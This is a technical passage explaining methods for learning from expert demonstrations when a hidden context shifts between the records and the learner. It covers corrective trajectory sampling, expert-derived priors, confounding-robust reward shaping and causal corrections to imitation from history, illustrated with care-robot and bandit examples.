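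$$d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s,a) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{(s^i_t,a^i_t)=(s,a)\}.$$

The sum over $t$ is the occupancy of a single trajectory, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of these occupancies. *Corrective trajectory sampling* (CTS) chooses the weights that bring this average as close as possible to the learner's occupancy.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist without giving a formula for them. Importance sampling, a standard way to make data from one distribution stand in for data from another, provides one:

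$$w_i \ \propto\ \frac{P_{\rho}(\tau_i)}{P_{\rho_e}(\tau_i)} = \sum_x P_{\rho_e}(x \mid \tau_i)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_e(x)}.$$

A trajectory $\tau_i$ gets more weight if it probably came from a context that is more common under $\rho$ than it was in the records. For example, if the records contain 70 left starts and 30 right starts, reweighting them to a 30/70 mix requires a weight of $0.3/70 \approx 0.004$ for each left start and $0.7/30 \approx 0.023$ for each right start. The learner cannot evaluate the formula because it has access to neither $\rho_e$ nor the contexts behind the trajectories. But it can search for the weights that minimize the divergence, and the formula guarantees that good weights exist.

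Uneven weights make the data less informative. By the usual measure, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, these 100 weighted records are worth about 57 equally weighted ones.

The weights apply to complete episodes, and this affects the penalty. In the task with two decisions, first a sleeve and then a trouser leg, the carer's file contains only "left, left" and "right, right". Under any weighting of these episodes, the share of left sleeves equals the share of left trouser legs. A robot that always starts with the left sleeve and then the right trouser leg is therefore at a total variation distance of 0.5 from every weighting. If the program could weight single decisions, it could take the left sleeves from some episodes and the right trouser legs from others, and the penalty would disappear.

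Weights on trajectories still allow more than weights on contexts do. Suppose sleeves catch at the earlier rates and the file records each catch. Then 10% of the expert's episodes include a catch under every mix of contexts. Weights on trajectories can change that share, for example by selecting only the episodes without a catch or by giving most of the weight to those with one.

This freedom removes useful information. On the 30% ward, the reversed policy has catches in 60% of episodes, so it is at a distance of at least 0.5 from anything the expert would produce under any context mix. With trajectory weights the distance is 0, because the program can give 60% of the weight to the few records with catches. The two-line proof still works when the records are unlimited, since more freedom can only lower a penalty that is already zero for the expert. But the penalty based on trajectories doesn't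 steer the robot away from the reversed policy before the nurse has scored any starts, as a penalty based on contexts would.

### The training loop

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a practical version of the method as Algorithm 2 and spell out its details in Algorithm 4. Each round has five steps:

1. **Roll out.** The learner runs its current policy and stores the state-action pairs it visits, 19,200 of them in their experiments.
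2. **Choose weights.** The program looks for trajectory weights that bring the records as close as possible to the rollouts.
3. **Fit the discriminator.** The program draws batches of 128 pairs from the rollouts and from the weighted records. It then adjusts $g$ to lower a loss, the average of $f^*(g)$ on the records minus the average of $g$ on the rollouts.
4. **Adjust the reward.** It replaces $r(s,a,x)$ with $r(s,a,x) - \lambda g(s,a)$.
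5. **Update the policy.** It runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted reward. They used proximal policy optimization, a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

If the robot already follows the expert's policy on the 30% ward, its rollouts contain 30% left starts. The program can shift the weights until the left starts in the file carry 30% of the total. The discriminator is then 0 for both sides, and the robot trains on the true reward. Without the second step, the robot would train on the misleading rewards of −1.67 and 1.14.

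The second and third steps depend on each other, because the program needs a fitted discriminator to measure the divergence for a given set of weights. Algorithm 4 trains a separate copy of the discriminator for each candidate set and keeps one. In the 2021 version, the printed rule keeps the copy with the lowest loss. That loss estimates the negative of the divergence, so the rule would choose the weights that put the records farthest from the rollouts. The method needs the copy with the highest loss after training.

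A learner may visit pairs that never occur in the records, which would make the ratio $p/q$ infinite. To prevent this, Tennenholtz and colleagues mix the learner's own samples into the comparison sample. They set $\alpha = 0.9$, so 90% of the comparison sample comes from the learner and 10% from the expert, and the ratio can never exceed $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. The divergence is still 0 only when the learner matches the weighted records, but it is otherwise much smaller. For example, if 30% of the learner's starts are left starts, compared with 70% in the records, mixing reduces the chi-squared divergence from 0.76 to 0.007.

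Since the size of the penalty varies so much with such choices, they did not fix $\lambda$ in advance. They trained on $(1-\lambda)r + \lambda g$, with $g$ now counted as a bonus, and set

$$\lambda = \frac{r_{\text{mean}}}{r_{\text{mean}} + g_{\text{mean}}},$$

where the two means are averages over recent experience. This makes reward and bonus contribute equally on average. If the mean reward is 0.2 and the mean bonus is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and each contributes 0.15. The formula behaves badly for a learner that has not earned anything yet. Its mean reward is 0, so $\lambda$ is also 0 and the learner ignores the records at the stage when it needs them most.

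### Searching for good weights

Algorithm 4 draws candidate weights uniformly at random from all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. This search works poorly when there are many records, because a random set of weights then gives each group of trajectories a total weight close to its share of the records.

With 70 left starts among 100 records, the total weight on the left starts follows a Beta(70, 30) distribution, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/101}$, or about 4.6 percentage points. Matching the 30% ward requires a total of 0.3, which is nearly nine standard deviations below the mean, and the chance that one draw is that low is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. The lowest of 10,000 draws would typically be around 52%. With such a draw and a large $\lambda$, the robot would settle at a left share of 52% and a value of 0.78, which is better than the 0.6 it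 gets without correction but well short of 1.

Collecting more records makes the problem worse. With 1,000 records, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 points, so random weights stay even closer to the old mix.

In their experiments, Tennenholtz and colleagues searched with Nevergrad, a library of gradient-free optimizers, with a budget of 10,000. An optimizer can build on the best weights it has found so far, so it can reach mixes that independent draws almost never produce.

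The search is much easier when the occupancies fit in a table. The weighted occupancy is linear in the weights, and an f-divergence is convex in its second argument, so every local minimum is global and standard convex solvers can find it. In the two-patient example, the only number to choose is the total weight on left starts.

### Why the idealized version converges

Algorithm 1 is an idealized version of the loop that uses exact occupancies. By Theorem 4, it reaches an $\epsilon$-optimal solution of P2 using on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples if the reinforcement learning step in each round $k$ finds a policy within $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best one for that round's adjusted reward.

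The proof relies on *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), which studies tasks where the goal is to minimize a convex function of the occupancy. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Ordinary reinforcement learning covers only the linear case, in which the score is a sum of occupancy times reward.

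The penalty in P2 is convex. Write it as $h(d) = \min_\rho D_f(d\,\|\,d_\rho)$, where $d_\rho$ is the expert's occupancy under mix $\rho$, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the best mixes for the occupancies $d_1$ and $d_2$. The average of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ is also a permitted mix, and f-divergences are convex in both arguments together, so

$$h\!\left(\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2}\right) \le D_f\!\left(\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{d_{\rho_1}+d_{\rho_2}}{2}\right) \le \tfrac12 h(d_1) + \tfrac12 h(d_2).$$

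The same argument works for weights on trajectories. The value $v(\pi)$ is linear in the occupancies if their table has a separate entry for each context, which is possible because the learner sees the context. P2 therefore amounts to minimizing the convex function $F = -v + \lambda h$ over the occupancies that policies can produce.

Zahavy and colleagues solve such problems as a game between two algorithms. A *cost player* sets a cost for each state-action pair, and a *policy player* searches for a policy with a low total cost. The cost player uses a rule called *follow the leader*, which picks the costs that would have worked best against all the policies so far. These costs are the slope of $F$ at the average occupancy of those policies. The policy player finds an approximate *best response* by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to within a tolerance, with the current costs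 held fixed. Early methods for learning from demonstrations fit the same scheme, with the distance to the expert's occupancy as $F$.

This example runs the game on the misleading Problem P1, using the 30% ward, the chi-squared divergence and $\lambda = 1$, and starting from the expert's policy. The table gives the adjusted rewards for a patient who needs a right start.

| Round | Average left share so far | Adjusted reward, left | Adjusted reward, right | Best response |
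|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.14 | −1.67 | Always left |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.67 | Expert's |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.11 | Always left |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.67 | Expert's |

The best response keeps switching between two policies, neither of which solves P1 exactly, but the average left share approaches the exact solution, 0.595, which has a value of 0.705. The guarantee therefore covers the average of the past policies, which the robot can run in the same way as the mean policy. With the corrected penalty of P2, its slope is 0 in the first round, and the best response is the expert's policy from then on.

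The $1/\epsilon^4$ sample bound combines the number of rounds with the samples needed in each. The error after $K$ rounds is on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the game needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Round $k$ requires solving a reinforcement learning problem to accuracy $1/\sqrt{k}$, which takes on the order of $k$ samples. Adding $1 + 2 + \cdots + K$ gives about $K^2/2$ samples. This total is on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16.

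The bound also grows with the number of states and actions and with the required confidence. The lemma that Tennenholtz and colleagues cite deals with long-run average reward, and its bound includes the square of the *mixing time*, roughly how long it takes for a process to stop depending on where it started. A contextual MDP always depends on the context it started with, so its mixing time is infinite and the lemma does not apply as it stands. Zahavy and colleagues state that the result extends easily to discounted rewards. In the discounted bound they cite for a single round, a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ replaces the mixing time. This factor is 8,000 for the discount factor of 0.95 that Tennenholtz and colleagues use in their experiments.

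The proof also requires bounded costs. KL and chi-squared costs have no upper bound when the learner visits pairs missing from the weighted records, and the KL cost has no lower bound when the learner almost stops visiting a pair. Mixing in the learner's own samples, as the neural version does, would keep the chi-squared cost bounded. The lemma also assumes that the cost player has the exact occupancies. A real program has to estimate them, which Zahavy and colleagues call the main challenge in building one.

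### Deriving the cost for the KL divergence

Let $p$ be the learner's average occupancy and $q$ the reweighted occupancy of the expert. The KL divergence is $\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}$, and its slope with respect to one entry of $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial p(s,a)} = \log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} + 1.$$

Although $q$ depends on $p$ through the choice of weights, the program can hold $q$ fixed when it takes this slope, because the weights already minimize the divergence. The $+1$ is the same for every pair, so it does not affect which policy is best. The policy player should therefore train on

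$$r(s,a,x) - \lambda \log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}.$$

This lowers the reward for pairs that are more common in the learner's visits than in the weighted records and raises it for pairs that are less common. If 30% of the learner's starts are left starts, compared with 70% in the records, the cost is $\log(3/7) = -0.85$ for a left start and $0.85$ for a right start. Once the weights have shifted the records to 30% left and 70% right, both costs are 0.

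Algorithm 1 in the 2021 version uses a different cost, the average of $1/q(s,a)$ over the pairs that the learner visits. This average is a single number, and subtracting the same number from every reward does not change which policy is best, so a program that followed the line literally would ignore the records. The error seems to come from the proof, which defines the KL divergence as $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log(p/q)]$, the divergence with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, and gives its slope as $\mathbb{E}_q[1/p]$. The correct slope of that expression is $-q/p$ for each pair.

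The printed line also averages incorrectly over rounds. It adds the new term to the old cost and divides the total by $k$, so by round 10 the cost from round 9 has only a tenth of its former weight. Follow the leader requires the slope at the average occupancy of all rounds so far. The weights should also be fitted to this average, but Algorithm 1 fits them to the latest policy alone. None of these errors affects the convexity argument. The result of Zahavy and colleagues applies if the cost is logarithmic, the weights are fitted to the average occupancy, and the costs are somehow kept bounded.

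### How much the guarantee offers

A learner that ignored the records and used only the reward would reach the same optimum. Its sample bound is also lower, because ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 10,000 times fewer than $1/\epsilon^4$, ignoring the other factors. Since these are upper bounds, they do not show that the records slow learning down, but they also give no reason to expect a gain. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 4 does not settle whether expert data makes learning more efficient, and leave that question to future work.

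The guarantee does not cover the neural version in Algorithms 2 and 4. Its policy updates may be far from a best response, its discriminator may fit badly, and its search may miss the best weights. With the adaptive $\lambda$, the objective also changes from round to round. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore rely on simulations to support this version.

In the two-patient example, the corrected penalty is zero for every policy, because the file contains both left and right starts and can be reweighted to match any left share from 0% to 100%. The penalty therefore neither misleads nor helps the robot, which has to learn which side suits which patient from the nurse's scores alone.

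The records can contribute more on longer tasks. Suppose dressing takes ten decisions, each with a left and a right option, and the carer always uses the patient's weak side. A robot that sees the arm has $2^{20}$ deterministic policies to choose from, or about a million. On the 30% ward, only four of them have no penalty: the expert's, the reversed one, always left and always right. The others use the left at different rates for different decisions, which no weighting of the carer's episodes can reproduce. Reward scores from one patient of each kind would then be enough to separate the four remaining policies. On a 50/50 ward, 1,026 policies have no penalty: the 1,024 that match the occupancy of a 50/50 file, plus always left and always right.

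## Judging whether the records help reinforcement learning

Expert records help a learner that receives reward only if they reduce the practice it needs or improve the policy it has when its practice budget runs out. The convergence theorem for corrective trajectory sampling (CTS) does not establish either benefit, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Four care tasks in simulation

Tennenholtz and colleagues used Assistive Gym, a physics simulator in which a robot cares for a disabled person. The robot brings a spoon to the person's mouth in the feeding task, a cup to the mouth in the drinking task, and a sleeve to the hand in the dressing task. In the bathing task, it washes the person in bed.

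The context consisted of the patient's gender, mass, body radius, height, impairment and preferences. The three body measurements depended on gender. The possible impairments were limited movement, weakness and tremor, and the preferences concerned the speed and pressure of the robot's touch. The learner observed all of this in its own episodes, but the records omitted it, as in arrangement A.

The learner's patients followed the simulator's default distribution. Each of the expert's patients came from a shifted distribution with probability $\beta$ and from the default one otherwise, with $\beta = 0.3$ for a small shift and $0.8$ for a large one. (In their main text, Tennenholtz and colleagues describe the shift differently, as an amount proportional to $\beta$ added to each distribution.) In one of the shifted distributions, 70% of patients had tremor, which gives these mixes:

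| Impairment | Learner's patients | Expert's patients, $\beta = 0.3$ | Expert's patients, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Limited movement | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Weakness | 30% | 24% | 14% |
| Tremor | 20% | 35% | 60% |

This is a fairly mild test of CTS. Even at $\beta = 0.8$, a fifth of the expert's patients come from the default distribution, so no kind of patient is more than five times as common for the learner as in the records. CTS could succeed by finding that fifth and ignoring the rest.

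Tennenholtz and colleagues trained the expert on a dense reward that combined the distance to the goal, the robot's action, a task-specific score and the patient's preferences. The learner's reward left out the distance, so it gave less guidance on which way to move. Each learner trained for 5 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

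In all four tasks, learners with records learned better policies than a learner with reward alone, whether or not they used CTS. In feeding, drinking and dressing, success depended strongly on the size of the shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues do not list bathing among the tasks where this was so. They conclude that correcting for the shift may improve performance significantly, and give the example of a dressing robot that does not learn to perform well without this correction. They report training curves for the two ways of sampling, but no numerical scores to show how much CTS added in each task.

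Uncorrected records helped even though a plain penalty can mislead a learner, probably because much of each task is the same for everyone. A spoon has to travel from the bowl to somewhere near the patient's face whether or not the patient has tremor, and the records show that part correctly whatever mix of contexts they contain. The context matters mostly near the end of the task.

The comparison also favors the records because the learner without them had only the sparser reward. The expert had learned from the dense reward without any records. An engineer who can measure the distance from spoon to mouth could give the learner the dense reward too, and the records might then add little.

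Tennenholtz and colleagues also ran the RecSim recommender with reward and a strong shift in the user features. Without reward, the mirrored shift had led the learner to a catastrophic policy. With reward and CTS, the learner used the records to improve its performance. This result agrees with the theory but does not show how much of the recovery came from CTS and how much from the reward.

### What these simulations leave untested

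No real patients took part. The simulated robot also received each patient's exact impairment and preferences. A real robot would have to estimate them, and if it misjudged a tremor, it would use the wrong part of its policy.

The expert was a single fixed policy trained in the same simulator. Human carers differ from one another and make mistakes, and the experiments don't show how good the records must be to help learning more than they harm it.

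The way the shift was constructed also guarantees that the records cover every kind of patient the learner meets. In practice, records may lack the very kinds that matter, for example if the old ward never admitted people with severe tremor.

Two useful comparisons are also missing. A run with $\beta = 0$ would show how much the shift hurts performance, and a run with the contexts restored to the records would show how much a perfect correction could improve it. The curves compare the learners that use records with a single score for the learner without them, so they don't show how quickly that learner was improving.

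### Turning the records into a prior

CTS assumes the robot can check the patient's arm. Suppose instead that it cannot, but the hospital assigns it to one patient for several weeks. The robot will soon learn from the nurse's scores which side suits this patient, and it can use the carer's file to help choose which side to try first.

Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, developed a method for this situation called ExPerior, short for Experts-as-Priors. It has three steps:

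1. Estimate from the records how common each hidden context is. This estimate is the *prior*. The method assumes that the expert chose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the long-run reward after that action and $\kappa$ is the expert's competence. An expert with $\kappa = 0$ acts at random, and one with infinite $\kappa$ is optimal.
2. Choose among the priors that fit, since there may be infinitely many. One version assumes a particular family of distributions and fits its parameters. The other takes the prior with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least information beyond the records.
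3. At the start of each episode, draw a context according to current beliefs, act as if it were the true one, and update the beliefs from the rewards that follow. This is called *posterior sampling*.

The reversed policy causes no trouble here. The robot observes no feature that separates patients into groups, so it does not have to match the patients it sees to the groups in the file. It only needs the fraction of cases in which each side was the right one.

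If 70% of the recorded starts are on the left, the robot starts on the left with probability 0.7. If a left start also suits 70% of patients, the robot's first choice is wrong $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time, compared with 50% without the records. One score is then enough to identify the right side. The records can prevent more mistakes when there are more options. With ten possible starts, exactly one of which suits each patient, a robot without records makes 4.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right one. If one start suits 91% of patients and the others suit 1% each, the records reduce the average to 0.54. If one suits 55% and the others 5% each, the average is 2.6, and if all ten are equally common, it is still 4.5.

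The experiments of Balazadeh and colleagues follow the same pattern. Their main tests used *bandits* (repeated one-step decisions) with ten options, 1,000 demonstrations and 1,500 episodes. They measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. They grouped the tests by the entropy of the best option, which is low when the same option is nearly always best.

| Entropy of the best option | ExPerior, fitted prior | ExPerior, maximum entropy | Learner given the true prior |
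|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0.7 | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 6.8 | 25.7 | 7.3 |
| Above 1.6 | 24.5 | 41.3 | 21.5 |

The maximum-entropy version did worse mainly because it samples from its posterior only approximately. A learner with the true prior and the same approximation had regrets of 11.0, 21.2 and 39.9. Learners that ignored the records did about equally well at every level of entropy, so the benefit of the records shrank as the best option became less predictable. Assuming the wrong family for the prior, by fitting a normal distribution instead of a Beta distribution, raised the regret to between 460 and 550.

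Imperfect experts did little damage in the bandit tests. With $\kappa$ set to 1, the fitted version had a regret of 9.1 when the experts were optimal and 8.6 when they chose at random half the time, but 22.8 when they always chose at random.

The results were similar in Deep Sea, a 30-by-30 grid where the learner reaches the reward only after a long run of correct moves. ExPerior beat the learner without records for every distribution of the goal's position, but the gap narrowed as the position became less predictable. In Frozen Lake, a small grid with a hidden hazard, ExPerior did no better than a learner without records when the experts were nearly random. In that case, a competing method that assigns optimistic rewards to the demonstrations came close to the optimum, but it did very badly in other versions of the task, so neither method was reliably better.

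ExPerior assumes that the records and the new task have the same context mix. If 70% of the records are marked "left" but only 30% of the new patients need a left start, the first choice is wrong 58% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. If the prior has not ruled out the true context, the nurse's score still corrects the error after one start, so the loss is much smaller than a matching policy can incur without reward. For tasks with several steps, Balazadeh and colleagues also assume that the context does not affect the transitions. They prove a regret bound only for a related bandit algorithm.

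ExPerior is a better choice than CTS when the learner can't see the context but meets the same one over many episodes, as a tutor does with one pupil. If the context is new in every episode, as when each episode involves a different patient, what the learner found out about the last one is of no use. CTS is the better choice when the learner can see the context and the mix of contexts may have changed.

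### Turning the records into a shaping reward

Some records include rewards, and these can indicate how promising each state is. Let $\phi(s)$ be such an estimate, called a *potential*. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the learner trains on

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

so it gets a bonus as soon as it reaches a more promising state and does not have to wait for the real reward. The bonuses cancel over a long episode. As long as $\phi$ is bounded,

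$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big] = -\phi(s_0).$$

This total depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change. The best policy is therefore the same for any potential, and a bad potential can only slow learning down.

The difficulty is to find a good potential when a hidden variable has influenced the records. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use an upper bound on the value of each state. If $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the demonstrator chose $a$, $\tilde r$ is the average recorded reward, and no reward exceeds $b$, the bound satisfies

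$$\bar V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ p(a \mid s)\big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E\, \bar V(s')\big] + \big(1-p(a \mid s)\big)\big[b + \gamma \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The first bracket covers the cases where the demonstrator chose $a$, so the records show what happened. The second covers all other cases, where the records don't show what $a$ would have led to, so the formula assumes the highest possible reward and the best possible next state.

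In the earlier log, carers started on the left with half the patients, and 80% of those starts went well. For a robot that always starts on the left, the bound is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$. The true success rate was 0.8 in one model of that log and 0.5 in the other, so the bound holds for both. The bound is tightest where demonstrators nearly always did the same thing. If the carers had started on the left 95% of the time, it would be 0.81.

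The proof assumes that every action occurs in every state in the records, and that the hidden variable is redrawn at each step. A context that lasts a whole episode breaks the second assumption. The program for continuous control also departs from the formula. For example, it averages over recorded actions instead of taking the maximum, so its output may not be a true upper bound. Neither problem affects the cancellation of the bonuses.

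Juliani and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots. They removed one or more sensor readings from both the data and what the learner could observe, which gave 18 settings. The table compares the best average score of a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with and without shaping. The last column is for a version with memory, which can partly infer the missing readings from earlier ones.

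| Robot and hidden reading | No records | Shaping from records | Memory, no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, leg angle | 3,283 | 3,582 | 1,601 |
| Half-cheetah, front tip angle | 2,013 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Walker, forward velocity | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
| Ant, angular velocity of torso | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

Shaping raised the score in 15 of the 18 settings, by 29% on average. About half of that average comes from a single setting, where the score nearly quadrupled. The median gain was 9%. The memory version had a higher average than shaping but was worse than the plain learner in more than half of the settings.

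Some of these gains are uncertain. When two averages each come from five runs, they must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations of a single run to pass a standard 5% significance test. The gain for the thigh angle nearly doubled the score but is only about 1.3 standard deviations, while the gain for the leg angle is more than 3. Juliani and colleagues also tried four sizes of bonus for each robot and kept the best, an advantage the learner without records did not have. They list a discount factor of 1 for the bonus and 0.99 for learning. If they used these values, the bonuses do not cancel exactly and the guarantee does not strictly apply.

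The experiment provides direct evidence of faster learning. With its forward velocity hidden, the Hopper passed a score of 3,000 after about 400,000 steps with shaping and almost 900,000 without, but the final scores were similar. Records from mediocre demonstrators also helped, though less than records from experts.

Shaping is preferable to CTS when the records include rewards and come from people of mixed ability, or when they may lack some contexts. A gap in the records makes the potential less informative but doesn't change the best policy. Shaping can't use the carer's file because it has no rewards. It also fits poorly with PPO, which commonly adds up rewards over many steps, so most of the bonuses cancel before they can influence learning.

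All these methods need further practice. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, propose a way to plan from the log alone when practice is impossible. Their method requires logged rewards and suitable proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden context.

### A test protocol

An engineer who has a simulator, or can safely run trials, can test whether a particular set of records helps:

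1. **Train without records.** Use the same algorithm, the same number of runs and the same effort in tuning, and give this learner the most informative reward available. Plot its whole learning curve and compare how many episodes each learner needs to reach a useful score. Two learners can finish level although one took half as long.

2. **Train with uncorrected records.** The difference from the first learner is the value of the records, and the further difference when CTS is switched on is the value of the correction. Repeat both with no shift, because a correction that helps after a shift may cost something when there is none.

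3. **Shift the mix on purpose, and test on held-out contexts.** *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses three sets of contexts with no overlap: one for training, one for testing within the same range, and one for testing outside it. The learner does no further training during the tests. For CTS, the engineer should first change only the proportions of contexts that the records cover, then delete one kind of patient from the records and see how much harm that does.

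4. **Report the results for each context.** On the 30% ward, "always right" has a value of 0.7 but fails every patient with a weak left arm. Rare contexts need their own test episodes. In 100 episodes with the default mix of the care simulator, only about 20 patients have tremor, so the standard error of their success rate can be as high as 11 percentage points. With 100 episodes for each impairment it is at most 5, and the engineer can then weight the separate results to predict the average on any ward whose mix is known.

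## Inferring the context from history when the learner never sees it

In arrangement B, the robot cannot check the patient's arm. A clone that looks only at the current state learns the average of what the expert did there,

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(a \mid s) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s, x),$$

where $P(x \mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ that came from context $x$. After training on a file from the 50/50 ward, such a robot tosses a coin at every start, however long the episode lasts.

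A robot with memory can do better if the context affects the transitions. Suppose each episode has six starts, and sleeves catch at the earlier rates of 10% on the suitable side and 60% on the other. A catch on the left suggests the patient does not have a weak left arm, and the robot can combine such clues over the episode.

The obvious approach is to clone the expert with a model that receives the whole history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$. The model is trained on histories that contain the expert's actions, but when it controls a robot, the history contains the robot's own actions. Because of this difference, the clone can repeat its first guess for the rest of the episode.

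### The five-armed bandit

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a five-armed bandit. One arm, chosen uniformly at random, is the best. The expert knows which one it is and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm succeeds on 75% of pulls, and each of the others on 25%. The learner sees the pulls and their results but is never told which arm is best.

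In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) use the same numbers to compare two ways of updating beliefs. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 first and the pull fails.

| | Prior | Expert pulls arm 3 | Arm 3 fails | Product of all three | Product without the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
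| Another given arm is best | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Sum over all five arms | 1 | | | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Probability that arm 3 is best | 20% | | | 33% | 8% |

A clone trained on the expert's histories learns the calculation that gives a 33% probability that arm 3 is the best. That calculation is correct for those histories, because an expert who pulls arm 3 probably knows it is the best. But here the learner pulled arm 3 at random, so only the failure is evidence, and the probability should fall to 8%.

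For any contextual MDP, the two beliefs are

$$p_{\text{cond}}(x \mid h_t) \propto \rho(x)\,\nu(s_0 \mid x)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,x)\,\pi^*(a_i \mid s_i,x),$$

$$p_{\text{int}}(x \mid h_t) \propto \rho(x)\,\nu(s_0 \mid x)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,x).$$

Either one gives a policy if the learner averages the expert's choices over its current belief:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_x p(x \mid h_t)\,\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t,x).$$

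This is the *conditional policy* when it uses $p_{\text{cond}}$ and the *interventional policy* when it uses $p_{\text{int}}$. After the failed pull, the conditional policy pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.27 and the interventional policy with probability 0.14.

The error grows with each failed pull of arm 3. Under the conditional policy, each one doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, because the learner multiplies them by 6 for the action and by 1/3 for the failure. After five failures in a row, the learner gives arm 3 a probability of 89%.

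Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each policy, in which arm 1 was the best. The conditional policy settled on arm 1 once and on a wrong arm twice. In one run it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five rounds succeeded. The interventional policy pulled arm 1 at least four times in the last five rounds of every run. Ortega and colleagues call the conditional policy's error *self-delusion*, and Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition *latching*.

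### Why the learner's own actions are not evidence

An action is evidence about the context only if whoever chose it had information about the context. The expert's probability $\pi^*(a \mid s,x)$ differs between contexts, so it changes the belief about $x$. The learner chooses from the history alone, so its probability of choosing $a$ is the same for every $x$ and cancels when the belief is normalized.

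In causal inference, an *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts the link to its usual causes. Let $do(a)$ denote an action set in this way. Then $p_{\text{int}}$ is the probability of the context given $do(a_0), \ldots, do(a_{t-1})$ and the observed states. The learner can still learn about the context from the states its actions lead to. If a carer performs the first two starts and then hands over to the robot, the robot should treat those two starts as evidence about the context and its own later ones as interventions.

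The error is worst when the expert never varies, as with the carer. A robot that uses $p_{\text{cond}}$ and happens to start on the left becomes certain that the patient has a weak left arm. No number of catches can change this belief, because the alternative has probability zero. On the 50/50 ward, the robot gets all six starts right with half of its patients and all six wrong with the other half.

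With $p_{\text{int}}$, one catch on the left lowers the probability that the left arm is weak from 50% to 14%. The chance of a correct start rises from 50% at the first start to 64%, 73% and 79% at the next three.

The interventional policy imitates the expert faithfully, but it isn't the best possible policy. In the sleeve example, a robot that always chose the more likely side would get the second start right 75% of the time instead of 64%. In the bandit, a learner that is certain of the best arm still pulls it only 60% of the time, because the expert did. Vuorio and colleagues add that the interventional policy may discover the context more slowly than a policy that deliberately explores.

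A context shift does much less harm here than in arrangement A, provided the transitions reveal the context. If a robot expects 70% of patients to have a weak left arm but only 30% on its ward do, its initial odds in each episode are wrong by a factor of 5.4. One catch changes the odds by a factor of 6, so the robot recovers within a few starts.

### A sharp boundary between success and failure

Swamy and colleagues varied two settings of the bandit: how often the expert makes a mistake, and how often the feedback is wrong. For each combination, they ran 100 trials with five arms and checked whether the learner made more mistakes than the expert, on average, after 2,000 steps. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert for some combinations, but a slight change in the settings could make it fail completely.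 In the failing run they show in detail, it kept choosing its first arm and was right only one time in five, which is no better than chance.

A short calculation explains the boundary. Suppose the conditional policy is almost certain of a wrong arm in the bandit of Ortega and colleagues. It pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. The average change per round in the log odds of the wrong arm against the best one is

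$$0.6\left(\ln 6 - \tfrac12 \ln 3\right) - 0.1\left(\ln 6 + \tfrac12 \ln 3\right) \approx 0.51.$$

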